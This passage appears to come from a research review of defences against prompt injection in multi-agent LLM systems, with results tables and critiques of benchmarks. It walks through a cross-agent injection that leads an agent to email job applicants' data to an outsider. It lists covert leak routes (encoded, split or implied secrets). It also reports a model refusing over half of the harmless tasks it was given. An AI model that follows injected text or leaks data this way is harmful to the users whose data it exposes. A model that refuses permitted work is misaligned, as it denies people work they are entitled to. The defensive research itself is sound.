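Companies increasingly use one agent to assign tasks to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In its example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for details of job applicants, summarises them and tells a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ends up in the summary. The coordinating agent treats the summary as untrusted, but pastes it into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner reads the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then emails the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

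The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data. The tests used a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among two to four agents, and covered 949 combinations of user task and attack for each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Each agent protected separately | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
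| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separate protection worked by crossing from one agent to another, so the remedy addresses a real fault, though a rare one in this test.

The tests of lost usefulness also used 112 industrial tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Separating instructions from data lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. The loss tends to shrink as models improve, though a more capable model doesn't always lose less. These tests ran without any rules on data, so they measure only the loss from isolation. In the ELBA comparison, the rules caused most of the loss.

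### Policies, labels and tired users

Critics of these designs point out that someone has to write the rules. Costa and colleagues partly answer this, since three general rules covered all 27 AgentDojo tools to which they applied checks. But general rules can leave out specific requirements, and the poor results for FIDES in the APPA tests came largely from rules that didn't include the order of steps or the exact recipient. Developers can state such requirements in APPA, but they still have to describe each tool accurately, and Kravchenko and colleagues warn that mistakes in those descriptions can create false assurance. This work is easiest to justify for a few dangerous tools, such as those for payments and outgoing email.

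Labelling data is a more serious difficulty, and the benchmark results understate it. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels reflected where the attacks would come from. A company doesn't have that information. If it trusts too much data, attacks get through, and if it distrusts everything, utility will probably fall below the published figures.

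Shim and colleagues reply that much of the necessary information already exists in email addresses, document permissions and contact lists. This information helps determine who may read something, but helps less in determining whether its text is safe to act on. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools. It marks their output as unknown and blocks a sensitive call that depends on the unknown label unless an approved procedure can supply a known one. The company can then add labels gradually, starting with the data its most sensitive tools use.

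Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many security prompts that they start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues use it as an argument for labels, which let a program clear routine calls and leave fewer for the user. In their tests on o3-mini, Prudentia needed about a third as many approvals as the basic agent. But they only counted prompts, and assumed without testing that users would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack. The remaining prompts also involve the hardest decisions, since they appear only when the program can't show that a call is safe.

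An attacker might also influence what the approval prompt displays. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's label and origin, which the attacker can't change, but leave the design of such prompts to future work. They also note that companies use approvals to catch a model's ordinary mistakes. Labels can replace approvals that guard against injections, but they wouldn't catch a payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier.

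### What AgentDojo cannot show

AgentDojo tests whether an injected instruction makes an agent carry out a particular harmful action, which suits the study of hijacked plans. It doesn't systematically test whether private data can leave in an encoded form, in pieces spread over several calls, or through the agent's choice between two permitted actions. A design could score perfectly and still leak the account number in any of these ways. For instance, the rule that Costa and colleagues used for email would let an agent send a draft containing the number in encoded form.

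TaintBench covers paraphrased data but scores only detection. Shim and colleagues test disclosure by omission and across channels but leave out prompt injection. None of these tests combines an injected instruction with systematic attempts to encode, split and imply the same secret.

The standard attacks are also dated. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their study because, they say, leading models resist its attack templates without any defence. Resistance depends on the attack, though. In the PACE tests by Li and colleagues, one type of attack succeeded almost every time against two undefended models. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, a cautious model or a good defence, and only a comparison with the same model undefended can begin to separate these causes. In the multi-agent test, the rate for GPT-5.5 was 0% with no defence, but Peters-Gill and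 colleagues caution against reading this as general robustness.

Caution can also distort the measure of usefulness. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the setting with attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues also point out that most of the tasks end soon after the agent has read something, so they rarely test whether an agent can keep working after its conversation has become untrusted, as an assistant that runs all day would constantly have to do.

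None of the 949 attack attempts against multi-CaMeL succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, whereas real attackers choose their own and can study a defence first.
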